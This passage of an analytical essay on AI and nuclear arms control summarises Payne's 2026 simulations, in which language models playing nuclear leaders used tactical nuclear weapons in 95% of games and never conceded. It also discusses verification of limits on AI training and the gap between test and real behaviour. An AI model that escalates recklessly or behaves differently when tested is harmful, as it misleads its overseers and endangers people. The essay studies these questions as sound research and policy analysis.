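In his 2026 experiments, Payne tested how three language models behave when they play the leaders of nuclear powers in a crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, faced crises over issues such as alliances, resources or fear of a first strike.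 Twelve of the games had a deadline.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them only as verbal descriptions, without numbers or ranks. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that raised them by up to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

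At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. A press release, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), attaches the figure to threats. Both readings have a basis in the study, because both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games too. The models differed a good deal:

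| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The win counts exclude games in which a model played against itself. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, after choosing actions that were slightly or considerably less extreme. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost when there was no deadline, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one, so testing it in only one setting would have given a poor idea of its behaviour in the other.

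No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats also deterred poorly, with opponents backing down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. Payne suggested that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. If so, the result supports the worry he raised at the end of his 2018 article and counts against applying Waltz's theory to machines, because the theory rests on that fear.

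The rules of the game may explain part of the result, however. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a side that gained enough territory won. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, so a player could win by choosing a war that in reality would have destroyed its own country too. The rules can't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 held back under the same scoring when it had no deadline. Payne warned that 21 games were too few for firm statistics on every finding and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. All three companies have since released newer models.

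A smaller experiment suggests that the rules of the game affect escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers set their own aims and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the experimenters told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis escalated to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the difference from Payne's results came from the goals or from the free choice of moves. Even so, their experiment is evidence against treating Payne's 95 per cent as a fixed property of language models.

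### Singer's objection

Peter W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, thinks such studies look for the danger in the wrong place. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that no government will let a machine decide on nuclear use. An opponent could manipulate the machine's inputs, and there are no data on fighting nuclear wars for it to learn from. Above all, leaders, especially dictators, would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Armed forces also have little use for AI in nuclear decisions, because they need it to find and strike thousands of moving targets, and most nuclear targets are large and chosen long in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

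This argument is convincing about the authority to launch, but Payne hadn't claimed otherwise. He told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody was giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", and that he was concerned about models that advise strategists. Singer doubts that leaders would blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. The report on the Chinese ship suggests that a machine could mislead them more easily if they were given its mistake as a fact and relied on it in making their own decisions.

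Singer expects AI to make nuclear war more likely through arms racing, misperception and speed. On misperception, he recalls that many leaders before 1914 believed railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. That belief hurried them into a war in which the defence proved stronger. He sees the same belief about AI today. Payne's 2018 article had argued that AI favours the attacker, and even if that is wrong, governments that believe it will feel pressure to strike first.

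Singer also mentions false images that have misled national leaders. Freedman and Heather Williams had written about information campaigns and crisis escalation in their Adelphi book *Changing the Narrative* (2023). According to the description in Routledge's *Adelphi series*, narratives provide the storylines of a conflict, and states fight over them. A government that wants to end a crisis has to persuade its opponent, and often its own public, that it means to stop. AI-generated pictures of an attack that never happened would make both harder to persuade.

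Singer's point about speed concerns hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled controls to manoeuvre around sensors. They could cut the time for deciding on a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Leaders in Petrov's position would have less time to look for confirmation from a second sensor. But, as with the hundred launchers, the pressure is greatest on a country whose forces cannot survive an attack.

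### How far the approach is the institute's own

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz builds his theory around states' confidence in their second-strike capability. He argues that the more confident a nuclear state is, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed, while a state that fears for its forces has more reason to automate. He expects AI's effect on stability to vary, because better systems may make nuclear forces safer in some cases and their owners overconfident in others. If Payne was right about the underwater robots, however, AI could also reduce the confidence that, in Horowitz's theory, makes governments careful with it.

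Horowitz published this in an American journal, the *Texas National Security Review*, and his main concept is the one strategists were using when the institute began. An article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine, applies Schelling's ideas about crisis stability to AI. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the Royal United Services Institute, also in London, discusses the subject in terms of escalation, risk and bargaining. The whole field uses this vocabulary, so its appearance in *Survival* cannot show that the institute has its own approach. Horowitz starts from the security of the forces. The articles by Payne, Orlando, Gielas and Mhajne stand out for their interest in how people make judgements, but four articles by four authors are too few to form a school of thought.

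The Adelphi series has covered AI less. None of the twelve newest titles in Routledge's June 2026 catalogue, the earliest from March 2023, names AI as its subject. Freedman and Williams's book and Marcus Willett's on cyber operations come closest. In those three years the series published nothing on AI comparable to Ball's study of nuclear command systems.

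## From nuclear arms control to limits on cyber operations and AI

The institute now does its arms control work mainly through its Strategy, Technology and Arms Control programme, which is run from an office in Berlin and headed by Alexander Bollfrass. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes, describes the programme's purpose as analysing conflicts, the strategies and technology that states bring to them, and what arms control can contribute. According to his profile on the website of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, Bollfrass studies the role of intelligence services in nuclear politics and how states verify nuclear treaties.

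The programme's podcast, first called *The Arms Control Poseur* and now *The Arms Control Primer*, has covered AI only a little. An earlier host, William Alberque, discussed autonomous weapons and human control with Simon Cleobury in one episode. In another, *Artificial intelligence controls with Simona Soare*, he discussed the mixing of civilian and military uses. Under Bollfrass, the episodes from February to April 2026 were about Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus, South Korea and Brazil, which all gave up nuclear weapons or nuclear ambitions. The next season covered treaties.

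The institute also runs the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual meeting of defence ministers in Singapore. In 2018 it held a special session there on "New strategic technologies and the future of conflict". An observer from the Centre for Strategic Futures, the Singapore government's foresight unit, wrote in *Reflections from the 17th Shangri-La Dialogue* that the session was well attended but new technology was still the most obvious gap in the weekend's discussions. By 2024, the special sessions covered AI, cyber defence and future warfare (IISS, 2024).

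### Willett on responsible cyber operations

The Adelphi series has dealt at length with limits on cyber operations, in which a state enters computer systems to spy on, disrupt or damage a target. In *Cyber Operations and Their Responsible Use*, Willett (2025) sought to clarify what such operations can do and when a state may properly carry them out. Marcus Willett, who has advised the institute since 2018, spent 33 years at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where he led the national offensive cyber programme and became deputy head. In the book's abstract, he calls cyber operations an inevitable part of international affairs and argues that governments share no clear understanding of what "responsible" use means.

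He had already given his criteria for responsible state behaviour in *Acting responsibly in Cyber Space*, a July 2021 interview with the security-testing company Pentest. A responsible state aims at a narrow target, keeps control of its software and includes a way to shut it down. It leaves alone hospitals, emergency services and nuclear command and control. It acts against criminals who attack other countries from its territory, and it stops sophisticated tools from reaching people who would misuse them.

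Willett's example of good practice was Stuxnet, a reportedly American and Israeli program designed to destroy centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It spread beyond the plant but did no further harm, because its makers had written it to act only on particular equipment. His examples of recklessness included WannaCry, a North Korean program that infected some 200,000 computers in 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. He thought the North Koreans had lost control of it.

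These criteria regulate use and mostly do not restrict possession. Willett doubted that states would give up an advantage by treaty. Russia had proposed at the United Nations to outlaw military cyber operations, and he suspected it did so because the United States was ahead. He also thought a cyber operation could spare lives. An air force can interrupt an air-defence unit's communications during a raid and then restore them, whereas a missile destroys equipment and may kill people. A ban on the capability would remove that option.

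Limiting possession is also difficult in practice. An operation against a well-defended network needs reconnaissance and access beforehand, usually in peacetime, and Willett pointed out that malware planted for spying can easily be used for other purposes. A limit on preparing attacks would therefore have to limit espionage, which he did not expect the United States to accept. His one exception was the spread of tools, where he cited Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group, as a case in which a government should perhaps have prevented a sale.

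Cyber operations leave evidence, and Willett considered it less difficult than many people believe to find out who carried one out. Private companies, for example, had traced the SolarWinds intrusion into American networks to Russian intelligence. Deciding whether to publish the proof is harder, because publishing it can show the culprit how the investigators got it.

Chatham House found in 2023 that merely possessing offensive cyber capabilities seems to deter little below the level of a use of force, where most cyber activity takes place. This is another reason to concentrate on conduct. Willett's approach fits Bull's definition of arms control, which covered the use of weapons as well as their number.

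Willett's criteria suit the agencies he knows best. In the interview, all his examples of reckless operators were Russian, North Korean or Chinese, while his example of a responsible operation was one that many people attribute to the United States and an ally. An Iranian official is unlikely to agree that sabotaging a nuclear plant was responsible because it was precise. Precision is still useful because malware that affects only its target is less likely to start a war by accident. As an example of such an accident, Willett described a state that tampers with a water supply to send a signal and poisons people when the malware malfunctions.

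His list of forbidden targets has a gap in the most important area, nuclear command and control. Ball had shown how much depends on these systems, so there is a strong case for putting them off limits. The rule would have to forbid spying on them as well as attacking them, because a government that finds foreign software in them during a crisis can't tell whether the intruder means to listen or to cut communications, and may fear losing the ability to give orders.

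### A missile and a trained model

Nuclear treaties mostly limited possession. Whether that method suits AI depends on what an inspector could find. A trained model is a file of numbers, produced by running a very large calculation on thousands of specialised chips, and it differs from a missile in every respect that made missiles manageable:

| | Missile in a silo | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
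| Counting | Satellites can see the silo, which stays where it is | Identical copies can sit on any number of machines |
| Inspection | Inspectors can look for an object of known size and purpose | They can test the model, but only in the situations they think of; a look at how it was made exposes secrets |
| Copying | Each new missile needs materials, a factory and time | Anyone who has the file can duplicate it |
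| Civilian use | Little, and the silo has none | The same model can write commercial software and analyse intelligence |

The second row matters more than it may seem. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when the game had no deadline, but less so when it had one. An inspector who tested it only without a deadline would have concluded that the model was cautious.

Many writers have concluded from the point in the last row that arms control has little to offer here. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the American think tank CNAS, judged a ban on all military uses of AI probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available. The National Institute for Public Policy, another American think tank, goes further and calls applying "count-and-cap" verification to AI a category error. In its view, states are competing over industrial inputs: computing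 power, chip factories, talent and energy. But chips and power stations are physical objects that inspectors can count, even if they can't count models.

In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a 2024 paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Eoin Micheál McNamara suggested that governments could track the chips used to train AI much as they track weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, and could license dangerous kinds of development. He thought other lessons from nuclear arms control could apply to AI too. Scientists had warned governments about nuclear weapons and helped to design the safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, had made it shameful for most governments to seek a bomb. One power could also begin with a voluntary restraint and press the others to match it, a Cold War idea known as graduated reciprocation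 in tension reduction. He proposed the European Union for this role because it lags in AI and would gain from a slower race.

McNamara acknowledged that the comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. The stigma on nuclear weapons works partly because they are hard to make, whereas AI is much easier to replicate once someone has paid for the innovation. Governments own and guard nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI, and the experts who advise on its safety often have commercial ties. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can write rules for them.

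McNamara's use of "strategic stability", by which he means great powers adopting shared principles of AI safety, is less convincing. Stability between nuclear powers depends on each side's second-strike capability, which gives both a reason to hold back whether or not they share any principles. He does not identify anything in AI that would give rivals a similar reason. The European Union's example may also have little influence, since the leaders in a race have no obvious reason to copy the restraint of a competitor that is behind.

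### Three inspections or seven

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, asks what it would take to verify a limit on AI training. The paper begins with the talks of early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

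Daley's point is that neither number came from science. A constructed example shows why. Suppose seismographs record M suspicious tremors a year, t of them are secret tests, and inspectors visit n sites chosen at random. The chance that they visit at least one test site is

1 − C(M − t, n) / C(M, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. With 20 tremors and a single secret test, three inspections catch it 15 per cent of the time and seven catch it 35 per cent of the time. If there are five secret tests, the figures are 60 and 92 per cent. Seven inspections are plainly better than three. But the formula does not show whether a 35 per cent risk of exposure would deter a cheat, or whether one secret test would matter, and those were the questions that divided the governments.

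For AI, Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access where they did not match. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's large training runs without restricting them. He thinks both governments might want this if neither expects a small lead to last.

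Daley first warns that evidence of compliance also reveals secrets. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared missile silos, which are distinct and easy to see, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places a training centre between the two. It is large and uses a great deal of power, but it may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector who checks its workload also learns how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

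Daley also warns that better monitoring makes spying easier. AI could combine innocuous reports with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's schedule, and an opponent could store the reports until it had a stronger system to analyse them. His final warning, about politics, draws on the test-ban debate, in which opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible but difficult, and people judged the risk largely according to whether they wanted the treaty.

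These problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which renew the fear of spying. Technically better monitoring can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

A given amount of training computation also produces more capable models as methods improve. If training methods became three times as efficient each year (an invented rate), then after two years a run at a ninth of the limit would produce a model as capable as the one the limit was meant to prevent. Daley adds that some models become more capable when they use more computation to answer, without any new training. Because models are so easy to copy, an inspector who discovers a forbidden run after it has finished is too late to contain the model.

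He proposes channels that reveal only whether the inspected side is complying, and that let that side check what they revealed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six small tasks, but this falls far short of a channel that could withstand a hostile state. He also wants joint technical tests before governments harden their positions. Scientists did this for nuclear testing, but it took them two decades.

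Daley admits that none of this can create an interest in restraint. If a large lead in AI would be permanent, whoever holds it has no reason to give warning. Nuclear arms control could build on mutual vulnerability, and he does not claim that AI has an equivalent.

### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Negotiators reached agreement on the 1963 test ban treaty by dropping the part that needed inspectors. Some governments and scholars now want a similarly narrow agreement on AI, and one reason is the poor state of nuclear diplomacy. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend it largely to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up. In May, a conference to review the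 Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without agreement.

The narrowest measure so far covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, should make that decision. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, took this as evidence of a growing international consensus. The promise was easy to make, since few leaders would want to hand the decision to a machine anyway, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observed that both countries remain opaque about AI's role in their nuclear command systems.

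Britain, France and the United States had already made a broader promise in a 2022 working paper quoted by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. They undertook to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because a president who alone decided to launch, but did so on the strength of a false report from an AI system, would still have kept the promise made in Lima. The *Survival* articles on human judgement were about people who act on what a machine has told them.

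In 2026 Perry World House started a project on what might come next. The centre argues that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. Concern about AI has created diplomatic momentum that nuclear talks lack, and China takes part as a leading AI power. The centre considers the usual objections exaggerated. Armed forces adopt new models slowly, so an agreement would not be out of date within months, even though the models change quickly. And because companies developed much of the technology, some testing standards are already public, and governments could refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

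The argument about slow absorption holds best for the nuclear command system, which armed forces change carefully, and less well for the intelligence that goes into it. The analyst whose report nearly led the American military to seize a Chinese ship needed only a language model and readers, and could use them without any change to a command system.
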